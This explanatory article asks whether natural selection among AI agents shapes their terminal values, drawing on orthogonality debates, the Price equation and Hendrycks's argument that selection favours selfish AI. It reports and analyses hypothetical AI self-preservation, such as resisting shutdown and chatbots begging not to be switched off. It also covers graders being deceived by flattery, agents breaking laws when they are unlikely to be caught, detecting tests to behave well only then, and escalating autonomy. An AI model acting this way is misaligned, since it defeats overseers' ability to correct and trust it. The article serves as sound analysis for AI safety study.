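# Natural selection among AI agents and whether it shapes their values

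## The claim that reality corrects beliefs but not values

Natural selection among AI agents occurs when some AI systems become more common than others because they are better at getting copied, funded or kept in use. It does not require genes. It matters to AI safety because it might affect the goals of AI systems. According to one standard argument that advanced AI is dangerous, training and experience will make these systems increasingly accurate about the world but leave their goals roughly wherever they happened to land. Critics answer that goals have consequences too. An AI whose goals lead it to waste money or hardware becomes less common than one whose goals do not, and after enough rounds of selection, such wasteful systems are rare.

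The dispute is about *terminal values*, the things an agent pursues for their own sake. An *instrumental value* is something an agent pursues because it helps with a terminal value. Someone who works overtime to pay for a trip to Japan values the overtime instrumentally and may value the trip terminally. Both sides agree that instrumental values change as an agent learns, since a better-informed agent picks better means.

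### The asymmetry between beliefs and values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument its best-known form in item 21 of "AGI Ruin" (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. He says some questions have something like a single answer, such as what the environment is like, how to find out about it, and which actions bring about which results. Developers train a modern AI by gradient descent. They score its outputs with a *loss function*, which measures how far the outputs are from the target, and then adjust the system's internal numbers in whatever direction lowers the score. A false belief leads the system to make bad predictions, which raise the loss, so the next adjustment shifts the belief. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality hits back". Training corrects a faulty way of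 forming beliefs in the same way, and the correction fits easily with everything else the system has learned.

By contrast, Yudkowsky sees "unbounded degrees of freedom and multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints" in utility functions, which rank outcomes by how much an agent wants them. The second half of that phrase means that an agent could have any of many different sets of goals and still endorse them on reflection. An AI that wants paperclips decides whether to keep wanting them by counting the paperclips that would result, so it keeps wanting them. An AI that wants digits of pi keeps its goal for the same reason, and neither AI has made a mistake that an experiment could expose.

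A more practical difficulty is that two goals can produce the same behaviour on every case in training. Suppose one AI wants its users to be better off and another wants their approval. As long as the graders approve of exactly the answers that help, both systems get the same loss and training does not favour either one. They behave differently later, in some situation where flattery wins more approval than help. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities will generalise further than alignment, meaning that skills will carry over from training to new situations more reliably than good goals will.

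His colleague Nate Soares makes the same case in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He describes good capabilities as an "attractor well", which AIs reach from many starting points because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. But what the AI is optimising for remains a free parameter. Soares imagines a team that trains an AI in video games to pursue objectives stated in English, to let certain characters remove it from the game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly. When its abilities increase sharply, the training that stopped it from persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely still holds, because that was an error about the world, but the training to accept shutdown stops working, because an AI with almost any goal does better by staying on.

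Soares's claim is narrower than the claim that reality doesn't correct values. He denies that any comparably strong well pulls an AI's objectives "towards your preferred objectives", but one could still pull them towards other objectives. And in his own story, the AI's reasoning about means puts heavy pressure on its attitude to shutdown.

Readers on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this argument has taken place, objected more directly that whether values get corrected depends on the loss function the developer applies. If half the examples in training and testing reward decent conduct, a wrong preference is penalized as much as a false belief. Feedback can also teach finer distinctions. A system that has learned never to lie, but not that lying to a murderer is all right, gets marked down and learns the exception. Defenders of the asymmetry replied that the correction comes from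 the loss function, which never quite captures what the developer wants, since deceiving the graders also earns a good score. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives a short version of this reply, which is that general capabilities usually lower the loss and alignment does not.

One defender of the claim gave an example that is harder to answer. A developer tries to build an AI that wants to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. The AI ends up wanting digits of pi instead, and believes (correctly, during training) that making diamonds will get it more of them. Nothing in its training record counts against wanting digits of pi. The complaint about loss functions seems right as far as it goes, because what gets penalised does depend on what somebody has chosen to score. But the score depends on the AI's conduct, which is perfect here even though the AI wants the wrong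 thing.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

This claim draws on two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is ("final" is his word for terminal). For example, a superintelligent machine might have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and that skill serves one end as well as another.

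*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different terminal values have the same instrumental reasons. The sand-counter and a machine that searches for cancer drugs both do better if they stay in operation and get more computers.

Bostrom thinks we can still predict an AI's goals if orthogonality is true, from the intentions of competent designers, from a human brain that the AI copies, or from convergent instrumental reasons. He says an intelligent alien would probably care about things like food, injury, predators and offspring because it evolved, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of them "even to the slightest degree". So Bostrom accepts that a history of selection makes some motives more likely than others, and he expects AI to be stranger than an alien because AI has no such history. If AI systems acquire one, the contrast weakens. He adds that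 for a superintelligence that may face rivals as powerful as itself, the convergent reasons get complicated in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend".

### Correcting an agent and removing it

Gradient descent changes the agent that made the error, but competition can make a population's beliefs more accurate without changing any agent. If a program that trades shares misjudges risk, its owner may notice the losses and retrain it, and the same program then continues with better beliefs. Or the owner may go bankrupt and the program stops running. Its removal leaves the average trading program a little better at judging risk, though none of them has learned anything.

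Selection can remove agents from a population because of their values, even when they have no false beliefs to correct. An agent might predict everything accurately but, because of what it values, give its computing power to anyone who asks. It would then run on fewer and fewer machines, and agents that kept their computing power would make up more of the population. One LessWrong commenter noted that an agent is also at a disadvantage if its goals offend others who can modify or destroy it.

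Yudkowsky does address natural selection in Item 21, where he says that we should expect goals to fail to generalise under it as well as under gradient descent. His example is humans, whom selection shaped for reproduction and who went on to invent contraception. But he is arguing that selection did not make reproduction the goal of the creatures it produced. The critics make the weaker claim that selection makes some goals more common than others, and both claims could be true.

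The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, doubts that anything like removal acts on present AI systems. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings has no idea what it is doing, but the future frequency of its genes depends on whether the markings fool predators. Boudry sees no such feedback loop for a deployed language model, whose propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. He quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who holds that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on whole systems that have to survive. This is hard to dispute as a description of training, but it is less convincing about what happens after release, when companies keep popular models in service and retire the ones that few people use.

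### The selection objection

The objection to this asymmetry is that selection can remove agents whose values make them worse at surviving, and it has appeared in several versions. Anthony Berglas gives an early and blunt one in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, where he argues that every agent has a single real goal, to exist. He imagines several superintelligent paperclip makers, one of which loses its interest in paperclips through a random error. Because it no longer spends effort on paperclips, it gets better at existing than the others and eventually displaces them. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point.

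In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace (2026) makes a more careful version of the objection, granting that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it. But lumpenspace argues that among agents that persist, improve themselves and compete, goals tied to intelligence and to keeping options open have a "systematic Darwinian advantage". Following the philosopher Nick Land, lumpenspace sees the endpoint as an agent that values the growth of intelligence itself. The general objection doesn't need a claim this specific, and one reader replied that ants do very well without being clever. Simple programs that are cheap to run and copy themselves quickly might do well too.

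Without that endpoint, the objection has three premises:

1. Many AI agents, and firms that run them, will compete for resources. They will differ in lasting ways, they will pass those differences on to copies and successors, and nobody will control which ones spread.
2. In that competition, agents that acquire resources, preserve themselves and get copied will become more common.
3. Differences in terminal values account for part of this success, so that a shift in which agents are common is also a shift in which terminal values are common.

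Conclusion: contact with reality pushes on the terminal values of AI agents, and those values are therefore not arbitrary.

The third premise conflicts with instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent that reinvests everything grows by 20 per cent a round, while a paperclip maker that spends a twentieth of its gains on paperclips grows by 19 per cent. If they start equal, the first is about 2.3 times as large after 100 rounds and about 66 times as large after 500. Berglas's overhead accounts for this gap. But a patient paperclip maker can put off making any paperclips until its rivals are gone, and then it also grows by 20 per cent. Commenters made more or less this point to Berglas, arguing that the outcome depends on how heavily each agent discounts the future and on who gets a head start. Competition would then select against impatience, but not against valuing paperclips.

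lumpenspace sees the problem and answers that even a patient paperclip maker carries costs. It has to keep the concept of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes, and it has to refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. These costs may be real, but the essay gives no estimate of them, and over a limited number of rounds a very small cost makes very little difference.

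### Four senses of "arbitrary"

Whether the conclusion refutes anything depends on what "arbitrary" means, and people on both sides use the word loosely. It can mean that intelligence does not determine values, that nobody can predict them, that no outside pressure acts on them, or that they have no connection with human good.

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence does not fix its values, and selection among agents does not refute it. If agents that love paperclips die out because they lose a competition, it does not follow that thinking harder would have changed their goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopaedia-style article, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, an agent with any given workable goal exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. In the strong form, building such an agent involves no difficulty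 beyond that of the goal itself. Both forms concern what a designer could make, so neither includes the claim that a competitive world would produce every goal equally often. One defender of orthogonality called that claim trivially false in the discussion of lumpenspace's essay.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that the philosopher Stuart Armstrong moves from the claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal *can* exist to the claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on what goals an agent could have. The second claim is easily read to mean that all goals are about equally likely, and the selection objection is strong against that reading.

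The selection argument also counts against the claim that AI values are unpredictable. If the three premises hold, selection gives forecasters a fourth method to add to Bostrom's three. They could use it to predict statistically which values are likely to be common after many rounds of competition, though it would tell them little about the first powerful system a laboratory builds.

The claim that values are under no outside pressure is the easiest of the four to refute, since any steady effect of values on survival is enough, however small. But showing that such an effect exists doesn't establish which values will result, because chance or the deliberate choices of developers can outweigh a weak effect. People in this debate who call values arbitrary usually mean that neither intelligence nor contact with reality *fixes* terminal values, which is a stronger claim. To refute it, selection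 would have to be strong enough, and last long enough, to narrow the range of values that survive.

The remaining sense is human good, which is the one the case for danger relies on. The objection offers nothing here, and lumpenspace says plainly that the argument does not guarantee compatibility with people. Soares worried that nothing pulls an AI's objectives towards the ones its developers prefer. A pull towards acquiring resources and staying in operation does not answer that worry, and it might well make things worse, since people need many of the same resources and may at some point want to switch the machine off.

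## Natural selection defined without biology

People who raise the selection objection apply a theory about organisms to software, so they need a version of the theory that leaves organisms out. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, supplied one. He boiled Darwin's scheme down to three conditions, which for AI systems might read as follows:

1. The members of a population differ from one another in some trait (*variation*).
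2. Later members tend to resemble the earlier ones they came from (*retention*, or heredity).
3. Variants differ in *fitness*, the rate at which people or machines copy them, imitate them or keep them in use.

Lewontin did not specify how traits must be inherited, and said a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through genes or through culture. He did not require competition for scarce resources either. When two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total. So AI systems would still be subject to selection even if the supply of computers kept expanding. A type of agent could double in number every year and still become relatively rare if other types multiplied faster.

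One of Lewontin's examples involves no living things. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, including one that resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0, so starting from equal amounts, there would be about 35 times as much of the mutant after 20 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Fitness therefore depends on the environment as well as on the variant, and an AI agent's habits could likewise help it under one set of prices or regulations but not under another.

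### Gaps in the three conditions

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, collected cases where the usual summaries are wrong. Lewontin's original wording required fitness itself to be heritable, which is too strict. If tall parents have more children in one generation and height runs in families, the next generation is taller, even if height has no effect on reproductive success from then on.

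Counting offspring can also mislead. Suppose every organism splits in two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Both types have the same number of offspring, yet after ten days a single A has 1,024 descendants and a single B has 32. An AI product that its makers revise and redistribute monthly has the same kind of advantage over one revised yearly.

Two of Godfrey-Smith's clarifications address common objections to the idea that software evolves. He holds that selection can work on variation that somebody has directed, although it then explains less of the result. This answers the objection that engineers change AI systems on purpose, whereas mutations are random. He also holds that offspring only have to be more like their own parents than like a random member of the previous generation, which answers the objection that successive AI systems are too different to count as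 copies.

Removal without copying is a borderline case. If disease kills more of one type than another and no one reproduces, the proportions change, but Godfrey-Smith would call this at most a fragment of natural selection. Similarly, a company that retires its less popular models changes which models are common, but produces nothing new until somebody builds on the remaining models.

### The Price equation

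The three conditions establish that selection is at work, but they do not measure it. For that, biologists use an equation that George Price published in 1970. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it from definitions alone:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

- z is the trait, which can be anything measurable about a variant, and z̄ is its average across the population.
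- Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next.
- w is a variant's fitness, here the number of copies in the next round for each one now, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies.
- Δz, without the bar, is the difference between a variant's own trait and the average trait of its copies.
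- E means the average over the population, with each variant counted in proportion to how common it is.

The covariance term is the change due to selection. The E term is the change that happens in copying, and Frank stresses that it includes all change not due to selection. To apply the equation to real data from a population, living or not, an observer needs the four things listed in *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018): an earlier population, a later one, the trait of every member, and a record of which later members came from which earlier ones.

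If three equally common variants of an AI agent spend 0, 0.1 and 0.2 of their earnings on getting copied, and their fitnesses are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, the average trait is 0.1 and the average fitness is 1.133. The average of trait times fitness is (0 + 0.11 + 0.26)/3, or 0.1233, and subtracting 0.1 × 1.133 leaves a covariance of 0.01. Dividing by the average fitness gives 0.0088, so if the copies are exact, average spending on copying rises from 0.1 to 0.1088 in one round. The three variants now make up 29.4, 32.4 and 38.2 per cent of the population, which gives the same average.

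If the owners retrain every copy and this lowers each copy's spending by 0.01, the copying part of the equation is −0.01 and the average falls by 0.0012, even though selection is as strong as before. The decline is small and depends on treating spending as a net amount, so that copies of the first variant end up at −0.01, perhaps because they sell some of the hardware they could have run on. If those copies stay at zero instead, retraining subtracts only 0.0071 from the average, which then rises by 0.0018 overall.

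Godfrey-Smith discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which the two parts cancel exactly. The trait is wealth. Richer people have more children, and their children are richer than other children, but many children end up somewhat poorer than their parents. Brandon's numbers meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet the next generation has the same distribution of wealth.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies the conditions for natural selection to AI agents and calls retention "straightforwardly satisfied", because any similarity between one generation and the next will do. That is enough to show that selection will be present, but not that it will decide what AI systems are like, because a developer who heavily retrains each generation in one direction can outweigh it.

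Selection also weakens as it reduces the variation among agents. If the three fitnesses stay the same and copying is exact, after ten rounds the biggest spender makes up 79 per cent of the population, and the gain per round has dropped from 0.0088 to 0.0041. A steady push from retraining doesn't weaken in this way, so it eventually outweighs selection unless new variants keep appearing.

Some critics complain that the equation is a tautology. Frank agrees that it is an identity, true of any two populations with a record of descent, but he doesn't consider this a defect as long as nobody mistakes it for a model. Nobody can use it to forecast anything without knowing the fitnesses and the changes that occur in copying, and those numbers are in dispute for the values of AI systems.

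A positive covariance also does not show that a trait *caused* the success. Suppose the model that writes the best code also flatters its users, and customers choose it for the code. Flattery becomes more common and covaries positively with fitness, although it did not help to win customers. Godfrey-Smith therefore counts a change as natural selection on a trait only if differences in that trait helped to cause the differences in reproduction. By that standard, a value could spread through a population of AI agents without being favoured by selection.

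### Drift

A covariance can also arise by chance. *Drift* is change in a population due to chance rather than differences in fitness. If a fire destroys one of two equally good data centres, the models that ran only there become rarer, whatever their merits.

A standard way to compare selection with luck is the Moran process, which Hindersin and Traulsen (2014) describe in *Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations*. A population has N members. All have a fitness of 1 except for a single newcomer, whose fitness is r. At each step one member produces an identical copy, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces another member at random. Eventually the newcomer's descendants either die out or take over entirely. The probability that they take over is

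(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

and if the newcomer has no advantage (r = 1), it is simply 1/N.

In a population of 5, a newcomer with a 2 per cent advantage (r = 1.02) has a 20.8 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 20 per cent by luck alone. A newcomer that is 2 per cent worse still has a 19.2 per cent chance. In a population this small, selection hardly separates better newcomers from worse ones.

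In a population of 10,000, the better newcomer has a 1.96 per cent chance of taking over, 196 times the 0.01 per cent chance of a neutral one. The worse newcomer has practically no chance. Even so, about 98 of every 100 slightly better newcomers disappear, so a useful trait would typically have to appear around fifty times before it caught on. The advantage starts to matter more than luck roughly where it equals 1/N, where N is the population size. For a 2 per cent advantage, that means a population of 50, in which the better newcomer has a 3.1 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 2 per cent for a neutral one.

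The formula assumes that any member can replace any other. Hindersin and Traulsen also put the members on networks, where a copy can replace only a neighbour, and analysed all six ways to connect four members. A ring gives the same odds as a fully mixed population. On four of the networks, including a star with one hub, better newcomers succeed more often and worse ones less often. But success takes longer. A neutral newcomer needs about 23 steps on the star, compared with 9 in the mixed population. Open AI models look more like a star than a mixed population, because many are derived from a few popular parents. The comparison is imperfect, since an outer member of Hindersin and Traulsen's star can replace the hub, while a hobbyist's modified model does not replace the original.

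### Which AI populations are large enough

A handful of companies train the most capable models. If five developers make up the population, a 2 per cent fitness advantage adds less than one percentage point to a newcomer's chance of taking over, and events such as a failed training run or a lost lawsuit could easily matter more. A newcomer that is twice as fit as its four rivals has a 51.6 per cent chance of taking over. So selection among frontier developers might well eliminate a value that ruins the company, but it would have very little effect on a value that reduces fitness by 2 per cent.

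Selection may also run out of time. Once a variant with a 2 per cent advantage has survived early bad luck, it needs about 465 rounds to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. That takes about fifteen months if each round is a daily revision of the instructions a company gives its agents, but far too long to matter if each round is a new flagship model. Hendrycks makes the related point that the number of generations matters, not the number of years, and he imagines AI systems that redesign one another within minutes.

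The size of a population of deployed agents depends on how many separate decisions people or machines make about what to run. Deployed agents look like the more promising population because companies can run many thousands of them, but the number of running copies overstates the population's size. If one company replaces ten thousand copies overnight, those copies do not succeed or fail separately, so in the formula they are closer to one member than to ten thousand.

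Public models give a sense of how large the gap can be. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counts 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and build on each other's. Reproduction on the site is very uneven. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) looks at models that handle both images and text, and at which of them developers had used as parents for new ones. Among the fifteen most-used parents, Donut, a model from the South Korean company Naver, accounts for 28.2 per cent of the offspring. Cebrian measures diversity by an effective number of parents, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each parent's share. For these fifteen, that number is about eight.

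Cebrian calls this a founder effect, biologists' term for when a population resembles the few individuals that happened to start it. Donut may have been better than the alternatives, or it may have been there early, and the counts of its descendants are consistent with either explanation.

### Weights and training recipes

The size of the population also depends on what is counted. Ten thousand agents with different instructions may all run on the same model, which makes them a large population if we count instructions but a population of one if we count models.

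A model's *weights*, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, are the easiest thing to recognise as inherited. A developer can copy them exactly or *fine-tune* them by training the model a little further on new data. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models as the organisms in an evolutionary system, with lines of descent that run through their weights, architecture, training recipe or data. It states as a proposition that heredity, variation and differential reproduction all exist at this level. The proposition assumes that descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, and it covers only a period when deployment conditions stay roughly constant, which in AI may not be long.

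In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey instead describes today's large language models as systems with "persistence without descent". Their makers retrain and update them, and improvements accumulate, but the models do not reproduce. The two accounts seem to fit different cases. When a company replaces its one model with an improved version, there is a single line with no variants, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero and all the change is change in copying. When hundreds of developers fine-tune the same open model and other people build on only some of the results, selection can act on the resulting population of models.

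The open models meet the three conditions, at least for some traits. Laufer and colleagues trace one family of 147 models back to a base model from IBM. That base model has eighteen direct offspring, and only two of them have offspring of their own, so reproductive success varies. Members of a family also resemble each other more than random pairs of models do. Cebrian found that the ability to handle images is retained very strongly. Of the models fine-tuned from image-and-text parents, 65.9 per cent keep it, while only 0.218 per cent of those fine-tuned from text-only parents acquire it.

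Still, an ability that depends on a model's architecture is about as heritable as a trait can be, and values may be much less heritable. Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance from the labels and documentation that developers attach to their models, such as licence, language and task, which are weak evidence of how a model behaves. They also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, so developers tend to change models in the same direction. Over successive generations, licences become more permissive, support for many languages gives way to English only, and documentation gets shorter. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures and developers' habits cause these trends, which seems likely. But a consistent difference between parents and offspring belongs to the copying part of the Price equation, so English-only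 models would become more common even if every model had the same number of descendants.

A *training recipe* consists of the data, the architecture and the procedure that developers use to produce weights. Hendrycks points out that a model trained from scratch still inherits in this sense, because its makers reuse datasets, architectures and training environments that worked before. Recipes vary, and developers imitate the successful ones. Retention is harder to determine, since a new recipe usually borrows from many old ones. The Price equation lets an observer divide one descendant among several ancestors, but in practice someone would have to decide how much of a model came from each source. Even a faithfully copied recipe may not reproduce a model's values, if small differences in training lead to different ones.

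### Prompts, agent code and personas

A *prompt* is the text used to instruct a model, and *agent code* is the surrounding program that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work unattended. Hendrycks expects companies to give their agents different goals, along with side-constraints such as not breaking the law, and some companies to choose weaker constraints than others. Prompts and agent code vary the most of all the candidates, because anyone who can type can produce a new variant in a minute. They can be copied exactly, and differences in success show up quickly because users drop prompts that fail and pass on those that work.

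Prompts and agent code probably meet the three conditions better than anything else in AI, and their populations may be large enough for small advantages to matter. But retention can fail when the underlying model changes, because instructions tuned to one model may work badly on its successor. Also, as long as people write the variants and choose which to keep, the process is closer to breeding than to unsupervised evolution. That would change if agents started to rewrite their own instructions and launch copies of themselves. It is also unclear how much a prompt can affect terminal values, since an agent instructed to maximise sales may pursue sales only because it values following instructions.

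A *persona* is a recognisable character that a model can take on, with its own manner and professed concerns. It could spread if users share the text that brings it out, or if transcripts of it end up in later models' training data. Personas vary a great deal, and some presumably attract more imitation than others. Retention is their weak point, because the same text may evoke a somewhat different character in another model, and the copy may move further from the original with each retelling. Personas are still an interesting case for selection on values because they pass on a character and not just a skill.

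A persona's success may harm the model that hosts it. Lewontin describes a mould in which an abnormal cell component multiplies faster than the normal one, while moulds that have only the abnormal kind die. Selection among the components favours the abnormal kind, while selection among the moulds favours the normal one. Similarly, users might eagerly share a persona that embarrasses the company behind the model, and the company might then retrain the model to remove it.

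### Pairs of humans and AI systems

The unit that evolves could also be a combination. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey asks whether a person and an AI device could become a single unit of selection, as two microbes once merged into the ancestor of complex cells. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Devices do not reproduce, but people could make up for that by copying the algorithms shaped by the parents' use onto each device a child receives. Pairs of person and device would then resemble their parent pairs. If a device also affected how many children its owner had, such as through health advice or choice of partner, all three conditions would hold for the pair.

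Rainey bases this on the idea that outside arrangements can impose Darwinian properties on things that lack them, which he illustrates with an experiment on bacteria. The experimenters started 60 communities in small wells, each an equal mixture of two strains, one glowing green and the other red. The green strain grew faster. Every 48 hours, they chose 30 communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, green had taken over every community after 35 cycles. When they chose the communities closest to an even mixture, mixed communities survived. Selection between communities had overcome selection within them, even though the bacteria had no way to reproduce as a community.

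Pairs of people and devices lack a strict rule of inheritance. Rainey notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions, but this is a loose form of retention, and no law requires anything stricter. Human generations also last decades, so by the time a child grew up, updates would probably have replaced nearly everything the device inherited. Those changes would outweigh the effects of selection. Rainey's argument shows that such pairs could meet the conditions for natural selection, but gives little reason to think that they do now.

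His 2026 paper describes a faster version, in which the AI's partner is a business. Companies differ and compete, but they don't usually leave offspring. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were all held in a portable AI system, its owners could install a copy elsewhere and hire new staff around it, creating a daughter company that resembled the parent. Competition could then favour whichever combinations of company and AI produced the most faithful daughters. Rainey expects that such companies would select, train and keep employees based on how well they followed the AI's routines. He compares the humans' position to that of mitochondria, the descendants of free-living bacteria that now supply energy to cells they do not control.

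## The argument that selection makes AI agents selfish

Even if natural selection acts on AI agents, the ones that spread might be the ones that treat people best. Hendrycks thinks this is unlikely. His argument has two premises:

1. Competition between companies and between countries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.

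Conclusion: the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

He accepts that selection sometimes produces cooperation, as it did in ants, so he also has to argue that AI agents are in a different position from ants. Both premises are matters of degree, since unselfish agents could stay common for a long time if selection is weak.

### Handing over control

Hendrycks first describes a world in which the argument would fail. A single well-meaning laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody develops a rival. Its researchers decide what nearly all AI agents are like, so selection has no variety to act on. He considers this very improbable, because customers want agents suited to their own tasks and many developers will supply them.

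In the world he expects, people give up control a little at a time. A company starts by checking everything its advertising agent writes. After a year without mistakes, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them. Later it just asks for a new campaign and gives the agent a bank account and the power to hire staff. Companies that refuse have higher costs and lose business to those that agree. In time, AI systems design their own successors, and people have little influence over which traits the successors inherit.

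People might hand over control even if they knew it was dangerous. In a war Hendrycks imagines, commanders may well give their AI weapons more autonomy despite seeing a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, because they expect certain defeat if they hold back while the enemy goes ahead.

His evidence that competition already works against safety is that AI developers have repeatedly given up some understanding of their systems in exchange for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was far stronger and could also learn Go, but its moves were much harder to explain. Large language models later turned out to have abilities that their makers had not planned or predicted.

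That seems a fair account of what competition has rewarded. But developers can decide whether to copy a system even if they cannot explain it, and people chose every one of these systems. Critics therefore object that people breed AI, while Hendrycks replies that a choice forced by competition hardly differs from natural selection.

### The agent that must not get caught

Hendrycks's main illustration of the second premise compares an agent instructed never to break the law with one given the weaker instruction "don't get caught breaking the law", or allowed to commit crimes whose profits exceed the likely fines. The second agent has all the first agent's options, plus some illegal ones. It may rarely use them, but it does better than the first whenever a crime would be profitable.

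Suppose that each agent earns 100 a week. In one week out of twenty, an illegal shortcut would bring in another 20, with a one in ten chance of a fine of 100. Agents that take the shortcut gain 10 on average each time, so they average 100.5 a week, while agents that refuse it average 100. If both types multiply in proportion to their earnings and start out equally common, those that take the shortcut are 2.7 times as common as the others after 200 weeks and about 147 times as common after 1,000.

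This result depends heavily on enforcement. With a fine of 300, the shortcut loses 10 on average, so a shrewd agent ignores it and earns the same as the law-abiding agent. Misjudging the odds also loses money. If the fine is 100 but the real chance of getting caught is one in four, each shortcut loses 5 on average, and the agent that never considers crime earns more. Hendrycks's argument therefore works best for agents that are good at estimating risk where enforcement is weak.

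Copies can also fail together, which averages don't show. For example, a regulator that catches one copy may ban the whole model. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a population of copies that each choose between succeeding at a task and behaving properly. In each generation, circumstances favor the same choice for all the copies, and only those that made it reproduce. A lineage whose copies always put the task first therefore dies out in the first generation where circumstances favor proper behavior.

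If conduct matters in one generation out of twenty, and f is the share of copies that put the task first, the long-run growth rate is 0.95 log f + 0.05 log(1 − f) plus a constant, which is highest when f is 0.95. Selection would then preserve good conduct in only one copy out of twenty. Real penalties are usually milder than extinction, and milder penalties would lower that share further.

### Selfish behaviour without selfish intent

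Hendrycks calls AI agents selfish based on their behavior, whatever their intentions. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, is selfish in the same sense. It makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat the ant, though the fluke intends none of this. An agent that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed can count as selfish even if it has no concept of a worker. So can a chatbot that begs users not to turn it off, or one so charming that its users protest when the company tries to retire it.

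His conclusion therefore does not require AI agents to have bad motives, but it also implies little about their terminal values. At one point he goes further and suggests, much as Berglas does, that AIs able to edit their own values would come to value fitness itself. The patient paperclip maker is a counterexample to this claim too.

The broad definition is also a problem for the second premise. Hendrycks describes selfishness as behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, "often at the expense of others". Without the quoted phrase, the premise is true by definition, because whatever spreads does the things that make it spread. Even an excellent medical assistant would count as selfish if every hospital wanted to buy it. The premise is only alarming if agents spread more by harming or neglecting people than by helping them, and that needs an argument.

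He also says that, for simplicity, he often calls AIs selfish if they are altruistic to other AIs but not to humans. He compares this to a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder. Its death protects relatives that carry the same genes, which helps those genes spread. AI agents that cooperated perfectly with one another could therefore still fit his conclusion.

### Cooperation in nature

Suppose that helping lowers the helper's fitness by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, b. If agents meet at random and nobody keeps track of who helped, agents that never help receive as much help as the others and lose nothing. Helpers therefore disappear, even though a population of only helpers would be better off. Biologists know several mechanisms that change this result. Hendrycks argues that most of them could make AIs cooperate with each other but not with people.

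**Direct reciprocity** is the exchange of favours between two agents that expect to meet again. It can sustain cooperation if the chance of another meeting is greater than c/b, where c is the cost of doing a favour and b is the benefit of receiving one in return. If a favour costs 1 and the return favour is worth 5, the chance must exceed 20 per cent. If AI progress reduces the value of human help to 1.1, the chance must exceed about 91 per cent, and if human help is worth less than 1, no number of future meetings is enough. Hendrycks expects something like this to happen once AIs are far more capable than humans. He points out that people cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens. The comparison fits the distant future better than the next few years, because humans currently own the data centres and pay for AI subscriptions.

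**Indirect reciprocity** works through reputation. When an agent helps a stranger, others who hear about it become more willing to help that agent later. This favours cooperation only if the chance of knowing another's reputation exceeds c/b. AI agents could perhaps share records of each other's conduct more thoroughly than people can, but Hendrycks expects them to use reputation within their own community, where an agent might be known for honouring its agreements with other AIs. Reputation also rewards the appearance of good behaviour. Volkswagen sold cars that ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test and polluted more on the road, and Hendrycks thinks AI agents could likewise learn to recognise when people are testing them.

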